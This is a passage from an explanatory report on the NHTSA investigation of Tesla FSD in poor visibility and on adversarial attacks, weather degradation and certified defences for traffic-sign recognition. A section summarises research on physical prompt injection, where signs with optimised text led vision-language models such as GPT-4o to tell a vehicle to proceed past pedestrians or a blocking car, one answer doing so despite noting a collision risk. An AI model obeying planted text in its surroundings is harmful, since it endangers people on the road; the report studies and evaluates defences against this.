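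#### What the regulator asked next

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency said that the drivers in the nine crashes might not have known that conditions were impairing FSD, or that they had to intervene. Public answers to several of the questions would give researchers figures they don't have. NHTSA asked how many real problems and false alarms two versions of the detection software had recorded in testing, and how far FSD can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare. It also asked how long the system takes to recognise a problem after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

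NHTSA also required Tesla to describe every change since April 2023 that was meant to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and to say whether the changes had made the system miss more real hazards. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. False alerts may annoy drivers less without the red color and chime, but drivers are also more likely to overlook a real one.

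The regulator asked for everything connected with "Radar Saves Us", an internal document Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. It said the document appeared relevant to changes in the detection software and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) infers from the title that Tesla knew radar would have helped, but the document isn't public, so this is speculation.

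Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended removing radar. In messages that Electrek quotes, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time and that ordinary radar made the combined system less reliable. The dispute matters more for the crashes under investigation than for sign recognition, because radar can't read signs.

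According to NHTSA, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" capability in April 2025 that it said eliminated the loss of vision caused by glare. The regulator asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, and an assessment of whether the capability would have helped in each crash. Better processing could recover detail that the camera recorded and the software lost, but not detail from parts of the sensor that were completely saturated with light.

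#### Tesla's position

Tesla has repeatedly said that FSD can't drive the car by itself, as ABC News' *US to probe Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' system after pedestrian killed* reported when the investigation began. NHTSA's Topka (2025) notes in an email to the company that the owner's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and pay attention at all times. On this view, a driver who can see the fog should take over without waiting for an alert.

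That is a reasonable instruction, but a driver can't see what the camera sees. With the sun visor down, the driver may see a sign clearly while glare blinds the camera. In the July 2026 letter, Topka also asked Tesla how it reconciled the manuals with conflicting public statements. Topka listed 15 of the company's public claims, including "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and asked whether each one was accurate.

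Tesla's detailed answers are mostly secret, so outsiders have the regulator's summary of Tesla's analysis but not the evidence behind it. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla argued that publishing its analysis of FSD's effectiveness would help competitors and could allow others to damage its brand. It asked for confidentiality without a time limit. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records another response that has no public version.

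Tesla's answers to the July letter were originally due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the questions, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, driver alerts and unnecessary braking. Answers to the questions about detection errors in testing and the quieter alert were still due on 12 August.

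No recall or final decision appears to have followed by early December. In November, Hill and Parkinson (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026) reported three more deadly crashes in which Tesla's driver assistance was in use, but the redacted public records don't establish whether poor visibility played a part.

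## How deliberate perturbation differs from ordinary degradation

A sticker and a splash of mud can cover the same part of a sign and cause the same misreading. But an attacker searches for a change that makes the model fail, while weather and wear change the sign in ways unrelated to the model's weaknesses. The risk from ordinary degradation therefore depends on the model's average performance rather than its worst-case performance, which determines whether an attacker can succeed.

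Ford and colleagues define both in terms of the error set E, which contains every picture that the model gets wrong:

average-case robustness = probability that a randomly degraded picture lies outside E

worst-case robustness = probability that a clean picture is more than ε away from E

A model's average performance under ordinary degradation depends on which kinds of degradation the car meets and how often. A model that fails only in snow could have an excellent average in Arizona and a poor one in Norway. Worst-case performance under deliberate perturbation depends only on what the attacker can change, even if that change is rare in nature.

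Suppose a patch of mud is equally likely to land in any of 1,000 places on a sign, and a classifier misreads the sign for three of them. A random patch causes an error 0.3% of the time, but an attacker who finds one of the three places can cause an error every time. If engineers retrain the model so that only one bad place remains, accidental errors fall by two-thirds, but an attacker who finds it can still cause an error every time.

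The average is also easier to measure than the worst case. If a model misreads 30 of 1,000 randomly degraded pictures, its error rate is probably close to 3%. To establish the worst case, testers would have to rule out every change the attacker could make. Ford and colleagues note that this problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient method that works for networks in general.

The kind of change and the way it arises are separate questions, so there are four combinations:

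| Kind of change | Arises by chance | Found by a search for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes to many pixels | Sensor noise | A typical digital adversarial example |
| Snow, rain or fog | Ordinary weather | The most harmful snowfall that software can simulate |

### How the two compare on the road

Ordinary damage to signs is common. *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017) analysed more than 97,000 signs that a survey vehicle had recorded in Utah. Almost 7% were damaged, including 1,500 signs, or about 1.5% of the total, that vandals had damaged. In North Carolina, *Designing an Efficient Nighttime Sign Inspection Procedure to Ensure Motorist Safety* (Rasdorf, Hummer and colleagues, 2006) estimated that people damaged 1.3% of signs beyond repair each year, natural causes 0.9%, and a combination of the two 0.17%.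 Paintballs, gunshots, eggs and tree sap were the most common causes. Neither survey tested whether a car would misread the damaged signs.

There seems to be no confirmed public case of an optimised pattern on a road sign outside research. That is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because people could easily mistake such a pattern for ordinary vandalism.

Both kinds of change can last for the whole approach to a sign. Dried mud stays where it is, and an attacker can optimise a pattern to work from many distances. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested this in a simulator on three driving systems built on vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text. They put optimised patterns on a bus shelter and a roadside billboard. The systems recommended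 the attacker's unsafe action, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian, in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, against 3.8% to 6.3% without the patterns. The errors lasted for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 sampled frames in a row, or roughly three seconds at half a second between frames, so voting over neighbouring frames wouldn't have removed them.

An attacker can also choose when the change ends. *Dynamic Deception*, a 2026 paper, proposes an attack in which pedestrians wear patterned T-shirts. They can stop the attack by moving apart, or keep the pattern in view for longer by walking at the speed of a slow car.

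Adversarial patterns also differ from mud in how they affect a fleet, because they affect only the cars whose models share the weakness they exploit. Suppose 10,000 cars pass a stop sign and 1% of them, or 100 cars, miss it because their cameras are dirty. Those cars will probably miss signs elsewhere too. If 1% of the cars instead use a model that the pattern always fools, there are also 100 misses, but they all happen at a junction the attacker chose. The manufacturer may be able to fix that model with one software update, but dirty cameras need physical cleaning.

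Drivers can usually see fog or snow and slow down, but when a pattern leaves a sign readable to them, they have no reason to expect the car to misread it. Some changes that nobody designed to fool a network are also hard to see. Ford and colleagues tested a network on noisy photographs, and it classified 57% of them correctly. On compressed copies of the same kind of photographs, it classified only 10% correctly, although people could hardly see the difference.

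A model can remain confident under either kind of change. *From Snow to Rain* (Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues, 2026) tested sign classifiers in simulated bad weather and measured their calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. In the heaviest rain, one classifier was right only 29.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 54.6%. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 84%. Confidence on adversarial examples varies just as much, from very high on the misread handwritten digits to much lower on the altered stop sign, where the wrong label scored only slightly above the next label.

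A classifier's confidence is a poor way to tell an attack from bad weather. Checking for degradation is a little more useful because it may detect mud or fog, but it will miss an adversarial sticker in clear view of the camera.

### Whether robustness to one brings robustness to the other

In adversarial training, software creates new adversarial examples throughout training and the network learns to classify them correctly. A network that can handle the most harmful changes can easily handle some kinds of milder degradation, but not others.

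Ford and colleagues compared adversarial training with training on pictures with added random noise. Both improved average accuracy over a range of simulated degradations but made the networks worse in fog and low contrast. Noise training helped more with noise, and adversarial training helped more with blur. The table shows some of the results, including tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects.

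| Special training | Test | Ordinary network | Specially trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | ImageNet with noise | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| Random noise | ImageNet with fog | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Random noise | ImageNet with low contrast | 45.2% | 39.0% |
| Adversarial examples | CIFAR-10 with the most severe loss of contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% |

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) proposed an explanation in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. A picture can be split mathematically into waves of different lengths, with short waves carrying fine detail and long waves carrying broad areas of light and dark. Noise and blur mostly affect the fine detail, while fog and low contrast mostly affect the broad areas.

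The researchers added one wave at a time to the pictures and measured how often each network failed. The ordinary network was sensitive to all but the longest waves. Both kinds of special training made networks much less sensitive to short waves but slightly more sensitive to the longest ones. With noise made only of very long waves, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two. Special training seems to have taught the networks to ignore fine detail and rely more on broad areas, which fog alters.

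The explanation is incomplete. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of wavelengths as fog, its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Real fog has a structure that random noise lacks. In their tests, training on a wider variety of altered pictures worked better and improved accuracy under nearly every kind of degradation. Seven years later, *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still described the features that survive structured distortions like fog as poorly understood.

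Martínez-Martínez and colleagues ran a similar comparison on road signs, using CURE-TSR. All their classifiers trained on 19,610 undamaged pictures, and most also trained on altered copies. For some, an image generator added snow or rain, either at random or after a search for the version that caused the largest error. In the search, the classifier trains to minimise:

average over pictures x of the largest loss L(G(x, z), y) over allowed settings z

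G is the image generator, z controls the weather it adds, and y is the correct label. This has the same form as adversarial training, but it searches over kinds of weather instead of pixel changes. The table lists accuracy at the highest severity.

| Altered training pictures | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| None | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial examples, limit 8/255 | below 70% | 54.0% |
| Random artificial weather | 76.1% | 59.2% |
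| Most harmful artificial weather found | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Adversarial training gave no protection in heavy rain and may have done slight harm. Training on artificial weather helped. In rain, it worked better when the software searched for the most harmful version of the weather than when it picked one at random, but in snow the difference was not significant. The best results in rain came from training on milder rain, which gave 70.2% with the search and 66.1% with random choice. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports gains of 5 to 10 percentage points from similar training when signs had lost their colour or were in heavy shadow or haze.

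Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used small classifiers and simulated weather, and didn't test whether weather training also protects against adversarial examples. Ford and colleagues found that noise training made networks moderately harder to attack.

For noise, part of this connection can be proved. The earlier formula for the distance to the nearest error is exact only for linear models, but it gives an upper limit for every model. If a model misreads fewer than half of the noisy copies of a picture, at least half of those copies lie within that limit of an error. For noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million raises the limit only from 0.23 to 0.48. A model therefore can't resist attacks on noisy pictures unless it makes very few errors in noise, and even a tiny error rate leaves many errors close enough for an attacker to use.

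Most of the evidence comes from small networks or old designs. No comparable test of a current production car's sign reader seems to be public. Until there is one, a good result against adversarial examples shouldn't count as evidence that a car can read signs in fog, or the other way round.

### Cases near the line

Graffiti can change a digit by chance. Of the 1,500 vandalised signs in Utah, 160 were speed-limit or advisory-speed signs, though the survey doesn't show whether any of the numbers had changed. A vandal who happens to turn a 3 into an 8 hasn't made an adversarial example, because nobody optimised the change against a model. The strip of tape in the McAfee test looked much the same, but it was an adversarial example because it came from a search. The car would make the same mistake in both cases, but accidental changes will remain rare and scattered, while anyone who has read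 about the tape can copy it onto other signs.

Mud that someone smears on purpose is an attack, but intention alone doesn't make it an adversarial example. Mud smeared at random is no more likely to land in a place that works than mud left by the weather. That chance is 0.3% in the example with 1,000 places. Someone who tried 100 of the places and watched the car's display each time would have about a 27% chance of finding one that works. This would be a slow black-box attack done by hand, and the attacker could reuse the place on the next sign.

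A billboard with a picture of a stop sign fits neither category. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes a Tesla Model 3 that kept braking for one that reminded drivers to stop for school buses. Nothing had degraded the image, and the car correctly detected a stop sign, but it treated the picture as an instruction to stop. The phantom attacks described earlier deliberately exploit the same mistake.

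A content creator in Arizona got a similar reaction from Waymo's driverless cars by wearing a stop-sign T-shirt, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Tricked by Stop Sign T-Shirt in Arizona* (2024). Some viewers suspected that the first car had stopped for the pedestrian rather than the shirt. Carscoops reports that a car also stopped when the wearer stayed on the pavement. That makes the shirt a more likely cause, but a fair test would have repeated the trial with a plain shirt.

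In another case, described in OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign* (2020), a Tesla slowed down and stopped for a Burger King logo. Here the car did misidentify the object, although the logo was undamaged and its designers weren't trying to fool a car.

### Text that a driving model takes as an order

Driving systems built on vision-language models add another difficult case, because they can read any text in view and may act on it. Planting text for this purpose is a form of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads for another task. As with the billboard, the picture is clear and the model reads it correctly, but it makes the mistake of treating the words as a command.

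In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) designed such signs without access to the inner workings of their target models. A language model generated short phrases, tested them on pictures of the scene, and used the results to generate others. An optimiser then chose a phrase and adjusted the sign's colours. Each sign had to work on several pictures, since an attacker can't know exactly what the camera will capture.

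They attacked two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, on three tasks. In the driving task, the model received pictures from six cameras and chose an action. In one scene, the car was waiting for pedestrians at a crossing, and the attacker wanted it to move. The table shows how often the models gave the answer the attacker wanted on pictures that the optimiser hadn't used.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
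|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Choosing a roof for a drone to land on | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Identifying a police car from a drone | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer without any sign, so in the driving task the sign added only 18 percentage points.

The researchers also printed signs for a test in which another vehicle blocked a small robotic car. GPT-4o told the robotic car to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. The corresponding figures for InternVL were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. These are rates of answers to photographs, not of collisions. One GPT-4o answer acknowledged that moving forward could cause a collision, but still told the car to proceed because of the sign.

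These signs count as adversarial examples because a search against a model produced them, even though anyone can read them. But much of their effect came from ordinary language. In driving scenes where the attacker wanted GPT-4o to proceed, the fully optimised signs worked 84.2% of the time, and phrases from the search in plain colours worked 66.2% of the time. A sign that nobody had optimised might therefore also mislead such a model, perhaps by accident.

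Other models have shown similar weaknesses. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (2026), Ling, Hu and colleagues assumed that the attacker didn't know the user's question. They chose text that models read reliably and put it where a model was likely to attend to it. In simulations with ten models, the attacks succeeded 70% to 98% of the time, depending on the model and task. On a real ground vehicle with a camera, they succeeded more than 80% of the time, even with changes in distance and lighting, rotated text and motion blur. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of assistants on wearable devices, found that success depended partly on how well the text fitted the scene.

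None of these attacks was tested on the sign recognition of a production car. Ling and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that vision-language models were still too slow for safety-critical control, and that driving systems used them mainly for supporting tasks such as describing a scene. The attacks will matter more if faster models are used to make driving decisions.

The model can't ignore all text in its surroundings as a safeguard, because a car has to obey some of it. Burbano and colleagues point out that a road worker may hold up a handwritten sign, and that a public street has no fixed list of people whose instructions a car should trust. They suggest, but didn't test, filtering the text in the picture or the model's answer, training models to resist malicious instructions, and adapting defences with mathematical guarantees.

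Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested whether models could tell helpful signs from misleading ones. The same direction to turn might steer a vehicle around a roadblock in one scene and off a cliff in another. They tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly on image editing and household robot tasks. The models often read a sign correctly but made little use of it when planning. Models with better spatial perception were more likely to follow misleading signs than helpful ones.

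Six existing defences blocked too many helpful signs. Chang and colleagues' safeguard uses separate AI agents to interpret the scene and make the decision, and assesses how far to trust each visual instruction. It preserved more than 95% of the helpful signs and cut the success rate of misleading ones to about 3%. This is promising, but a road test would also need to include road workers, temporary signs and attackers who know about the safeguard.

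### The argument that a vandal could just remove the sign

Many people doubt that adversarial signs matter, because there are simpler ways to interfere with a sign. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated the point with a photograph of a stop sign that had been knocked over. The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can easily remove, cover or repaint signs, and some already do.
2. Doing so is easier and more reliable than making an adversarial pattern.
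3. It serves an attacker's purpose at least as well.
4. Cars must be able to cope with missing and damaged signs anyway.
5. Adversarial signs therefore add little risk.

Plenty of evidence shows that people interfere with signs. Besides the surveys in Utah and North Carolina, The Blackshear Times (2026) reports that thieves took 105 road signs from one US county in 2025, and that each cost about $174 to replace. Iowa State University cites an estimate that crashes caused by missing signs cost $50 million a year in medical care and vehicle repairs.

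Good evidence supports the claim that removing a sign is easier and more reliable than using a hiding attack on an unfamiliar car. No camera can detect a missing sign, and taking a sign down requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wang and colleagues' hiding attacks worked in only 6 of 90 runs on production cars. The claim is weaker for other attacks. McAfee's researchers needed only one strip of tape to make a car misread a speed limit, once they knew where to put it, and a phantom attack needs only an ordinary picture of a sign.

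Whether removing a sign serves the same purpose depends on what the attacker wants. Removing a stop sign endangers human drivers as well as automated cars, so it is probably more effective for someone who only wants to cause crashes. Removal won't make a car brake for a sign that isn't there, although a thief could put a stolen sign up somewhere else.

Cars need to cope with missing signs, as Gilmer and colleagues argue, because signs blow over, some junctions never had the signs they needed, and no detector finds every sign. A map can help a car stop where a sign is missing, but it won't necessarily protect the car from a false sign or a misread number, especially if the camera's reading overrides the map. Engineers may also have planned for rare, scattered errors, while an attacker can cause the same error repeatedly at the most dangerous junction. This is one reason the industry has separate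 standards for safety and security.

#### Stealth

One suggested difference is that an adversarial sign can go unnoticed, while a vandalised sign attracts attention. Eykholt and colleagues made their patterns look like graffiti so that people would overlook them. *The Fluorescent Veil* (2024) proposes transparent fluorescent ink that shows up only under an ultraviolet lamp.

Road authorities may be slow to find an altered sign that drivers can still read. In one Wyoming district, inspectors check a third of the signs each year, according to Cowboy State Daily's *People Steal Wyoming’s Road Signs Because They Think They’re “Cool”* (2024). If they check the signs in rotation, an altered sign that nobody reports could stay up for up to three years.

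There is less evidence that the patterns themselves would escape notice. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a pattern in place for long without detection is still a significant challenge. Ma and colleagues asked people whether various attack images looked like something from daily life. For one earlier false stop sign, 63% said yes, but 68% also recognised it as a stop sign, so it would have misled people as well as cars. No one seems to have left a harmless test pattern on a public sign and measured how long it took someone to report it.

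#### Targeting machines alone

Another reply is that an adversarial sign can affect automated cars without affecting other traffic, which might suit someone who wanted to discredit a manufacturer or stop a particular vehicle. There is good evidence that such selective attacks are technically possible, since one of the cars Wang and colleagues tested repeatedly missed stop signs that people could still read. An attacker with a projector or an ultraviolet lamp could also wait for a chosen car before altering the sign.

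But a supervising driver can correct the car's mistake if the sign is still readable, which they couldn't do if it were missing. Attacks that fool only machines are therefore a bigger threat to driverless cars than to cars with driver assistance. Apart from pranks such as the T-shirt, there is little public evidence about whether anyone wants to carry out such attacks.

#### Repetition across a fleet

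The third reply is that an attacker has to design a pattern only once and can then print as many copies as needed. A vandal has to travel to every sign, but some attacks don't require a visit to the road. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) point out that an attacker can carry out the billboard attack described earlier over the internet.

The evidence that an adversarial pattern works repeatedly is strongest within a single car model. Two patterns fooled Wang and colleagues' Car 2 in every run, and the successful signs in Morgulis and colleagues' track test worked on almost every lap. The evidence is much weaker across models, because neither of those two patterns worked on the other car that read stop signs. An attacker would probably need several patterns to affect most of the cars on a road, while a single missing sign affects them all.

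## Defences and what they guarantee

Some defences have been shown to work only in tests, so a stronger attack or a new kind of damage may still defeat them. Others come with a proof that covers every attack within stated limits. A car can also check the camera's reading against other evidence, such as a map, but this helps only if that evidence is right.

### Training on adversarial examples

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the aim of adversarial training as a minimum over a maximum:

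choose θ to minimise the average, over pictures x, of the largest L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here θ is the network's weights. The maximum is the attacker's problem from earlier, finding the most harmful permitted perturbation. The minimum is ordinary training on the pictures the attacker would produce. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so the software usually approximates it by running a few steps of PGD on each picture, then adjusts the weights. A better search may still find errors in the trained network.

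*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones. The 98 trained against changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 averaged 53.4% accuracy under a standard set of four attacks, while an ordinary network gets almost every picture wrong under a strong attack of that size. On clean pictures, adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary networks of exactly the same design, by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

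Suppose a share p of all pictures is attacked and an ordinary network misreads all of those. Adversarial training reduces total errors only if the errors it prevents on attacked pictures, 53.4 × p, exceed those it adds on the others, 7.9 × (1 − p), so p must be above about 13%. Attacks on road signs are surely much rarer than that, so adversarial training would increase total errors. The argument for it is that an attacker can choose where errors happen.

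Theccuracy lost on clean pictures also depends on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) tested networks that recognise places from photographs. On one network, its method scored 47.3% under attack and lost 4.6 points on clean pictures. Plain adversarial training scored higher under attack but lost 14.3 points on clean pictures.

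This training doesn't work well against stickers, which make large changes to a small area instead of faint changes everywhere. Wu and colleagues added simulated stickers to 40 pictures of stop signs. Under the stronger attacks, their best adversarially trained network classified fewer than half correctly, and most versions did little better than an ordinary network. They then trained networks on pictures containing a small rectangle, with an optimiser choosing its position and contents to do the most harm. They report that these networks were highly robust to the physical attacks they studied.

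Training with rectangles might also help with a patch of mud, since both cover part of the sign, but the study didn't test mud. There is little reason to expect either kind of training to help with a dirty lens. Dirt on the lens lowers contrast, and the adversarially trained network that Ford and colleagues tested did much worse than an ordinary one at low contrast.

### Training on simulated weather and dirt

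Engineers can also add simulated rain, fog, blur or dirt to the training pictures and keep the original labels. The aim is then:

choose θ to minimise the average, over pictures x and corruptions c, of L(c(x), y)

Training on simulated conditions such as snow minimises the average loss, whereas adversarial training minimises the maximum loss, so the network learns to cope with typical bad conditions instead of the worst possible case. The training images need careful labelling because if simulated snow makes an 80 sign look just like a 60 sign, the network can only learn to guess.

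Whether the training carries over to new kinds of damage seems to depend on how similar they are to the alterations used in training. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) found that the similarity between the altered training pictures and the damaged test pictures strongly predicted a network's errors. It warns that progress on any fixed set of damage types may carry over poorly to dissimilar ones.

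Some tests on "unseen" damage are easier than they sound because the damage resembles what was used in training. *BIRD* (2025) trained networks to resist 15 simulated corruptions, transferred that robustness to other networks, and tested those on four more corruptions. Two of the four were Gaussian blur and speckle noise, but the training set already contained other kinds of blur and noise. A third, spatter, imitates splashes and is probably a better test for a dirty camera.

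The evidence on signs also suggests that training helps more when its obstructions resemble the ones the network will meet. Gimaletdinova and colleagues' networks coped much better with real obstructions after training on real ones than after training on artificial squares and stripes. Photographs of muddy signs would therefore probably prepare a network for mud better than pasted shapes would. Training with simulated lens dirt gave Temel and colleagues' simple classifiers only a small gain. Neither kind of training is designed to protect against a sticker optimised to fool the finished network.

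### Defences that informed attackers have beaten

Many defences try to find a suspicious patch and remove it before the network classifies the picture. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested nine of them, along with two certified defences, on person detectors. Adversarial patches cut the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100, to 30.7. The best of the nine, NutNet, raised it to 76.5.

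Those attackers had optimised their patches against the detectors alone, but an informed attacker also includes the defence in the optimisation. For example, one defence smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. An attacker who knows this can add a penalty for sharp differences and search for a smooth patch that still fools the detector. Zheng and colleagues found that attacks adapted in this way could substantially evade existing defences, although defences with complex or random components held up better.

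Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple white-box attacks easily broke most of the patch defences then available. Five years later, the attack in *IAP* (2025) got past all six patch defences it was tested on. It succeeded every time against one of them, SAC, while the best of the other attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time. SAC would have looked strong if it had been tested only with those older attacks.

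Breaking a defence may also soon require less expertise. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can write working attacks on published defences without human help. The paper describes this as hard but possible for the models of early 2025, and models have improved greatly since then.

A sound evaluation should therefore give the attacker the code of both the network and the defence, and let the attacker optimise against both together. It should try several kinds of attack, because one failed search proves little. It should also measure whether the detector's final output is right, because in Zheng and colleagues' tests the defence that located patches most accurately wasn't the one that protected the detectors best. It should report the accuracy lost on clean pictures and the time taken. PAD, one of the better defences, took about 30 seconds per picture, during which a car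 at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres.

*Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) presents SafeSign, a system that repairs images of signs altered by infrared light, lasers, shadows or projectors. It raised average accuracy by up to 54.8%. This is a useful gain against existing attacks, but it doesn't show how well SafeSign would work if an attacker optimised the light to defeat the repair software. Similar repairs might correct for small specks of mud on the sign or lens, but not restore a hidden digit.

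### Proving that a small patch can't change the answer

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch below a given size can work. One approach makes copies of the picture, each with a blank mask over a different part. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) explains that if the masks cover every possible position, at least a few copies will hide the patch completely, wherever the attacker puts it. It is difficult to tell which copies those are.

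Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, solved this with two rounds of masking. Take a picture of a sign that is 32 pixels square, and a patch of up to 5 by 5 pixels, or 2.4% of the picture. The defence uses 36 square masks, each 9 pixels wide, in a grid with steps of at most 5 pixels. Neighbouring masks overlap by at least 4 pixels, so a patch that sticks out of one mask fits entirely inside another. The software then works as follows:

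1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 masked copies. If all the answers match, it returns that answer.
2. If they don't, it takes each copy whose answer differs from the majority and adds every mask to it in turn. If all the new answers match that copy's original answer, it returns that answer.
3. If no copy passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

To certify a picture, engineers take a clean version whose correct label they know. They check that the classifier reads it correctly under each mask alone and under every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If the picture passes every check, no patch of up to 5 by 5 pixels can change the answer.

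To see why, suppose an attacker puts a patch on a 50 sign to make the classifier read it as 80. At least one mask, M, covers the whole patch. Any copy that includes M is identical to a masked copy of the clean picture, and the classifier reads that masked copy as 50.

- **Step 1 can't return 80**, because the copy with M gives 50, so the answers can't all be 80.
- **Step 2 can't return 80**, because adding M to a copy that gives 80 hides the patch and changes the answer to 50. That copy fails the test.
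- **Step 3 can't return 80**, because if 80 were the majority answer, step 2 would have tested the copy with M. Every second mask leaves its answer at 50, so the software would already have returned 50.

The same argument rules out every other wrong answer. It doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so knowing about the defence doesn't help the attacker.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same network without it. It certified 62.1% of pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the area. Its main drawback was speed. With 36 masks, it took about 0.67 seconds per picture, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 9 metres. A faster version took 0.08 seconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures.

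*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure, 75.5%, with a single round of masking. Its theorems show that a fixed number of masks, such as six, will cover each possible patch. If the answers differ, the software returns an answer that occurs exactly six times, or the majority answer if there isn't one. But a seventh mask might cover nearly all of the patch and restore the right answer. The right answer would then occur seven times, and the software could return a wrong majority answer. Without a proof that the vote gives the right answer in such cases, the 75.5% isn't comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

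PatchCleanser's certificates also apply only to labelled test pictures. On the road, the car has neither the correct label nor a clean copy of the picture. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved that earlier masking methods can't certify a picture that already contains a successful adversarial patch, even when they recover the right answer. Their method can, by using up to four masks at once. It certified 24.8% of the ImageNet pictures they had attacked with a patch covering 2% of the image area, while an earlier method certified none. It certified fewer clean pictures than the earlier method, 39.5% against 53.4%.

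### Why signs are hard to certify

Masking works less well for speed-limit signs than for pictures of dogs, because a dog remains recognisable with its tail covered, while a speed limit depends on a few strokes near the centre of the sign. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 GTSRB pictures, with patches covering 2.4% of the picture. With a small, normally trained network, each of the four central masks caused errors in at least half of the pictures, and the defence certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs.

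The researchers then trained the networks on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, placed most often near the centre. The table shows the results with the defence running.

| Network | Training | Clean pictures correct | Certified | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network | Normal | 93.8% | 1.7% | 72.8% |
| Small network | With masks | 93.2% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Normal | 96.1% | 4.8% | 74.6% |
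| ResNet-50 | With masks | 93.7% | 60.0% | 85.7% |

The 60.0% is the more reliable measure of security, because the attacks in the last column targeted the networks without the defence. An attacker who knows about the defence might bring the accuracy below 85.7%, but not below 60.0% on these pictures if the patches stay within the size limit. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean pictures, which was 99.2% for the normally trained ResNet-50 without it.

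Better training can't fully solve this problem, because an 80 sign and a 60 sign look the same when a mask covers the upper right of the first digit. The classifier has to give both masked signs the same answer, so it can certify at most one of them. The paper doesn't list certified accuracy by sign type after the new training, so the 60.0% may come mostly from signs with more distinctive shapes.

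Guaranteeing a warning is easier than guaranteeing the right answer. If the classifier reads a clean picture correctly with each mask applied on its own, any patch that causes a misreading will also produce detectably conflicting readings of the masked copies. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method certified 74.3% of GTSRB pictures against a 2% patch. The paper's own method, HiCert, also gives a warning when the classifier has low confidence in its reading of a masked copy. It certified 91.7% or 96.6%, depending on the confidence threshold.

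The higher figures come with many false alarms. On ImageNet, the simple check gave a warning for 16.0% of the clean pictures that the network classified correctly, while HiCert did so for 48.6% and 83.4% at the same two thresholds. An attacker can also trigger warnings on purpose. If the car ignores a sign whenever it gets a warning, this in effect hides the sign. Slowing down or alerting the driver would be safer.

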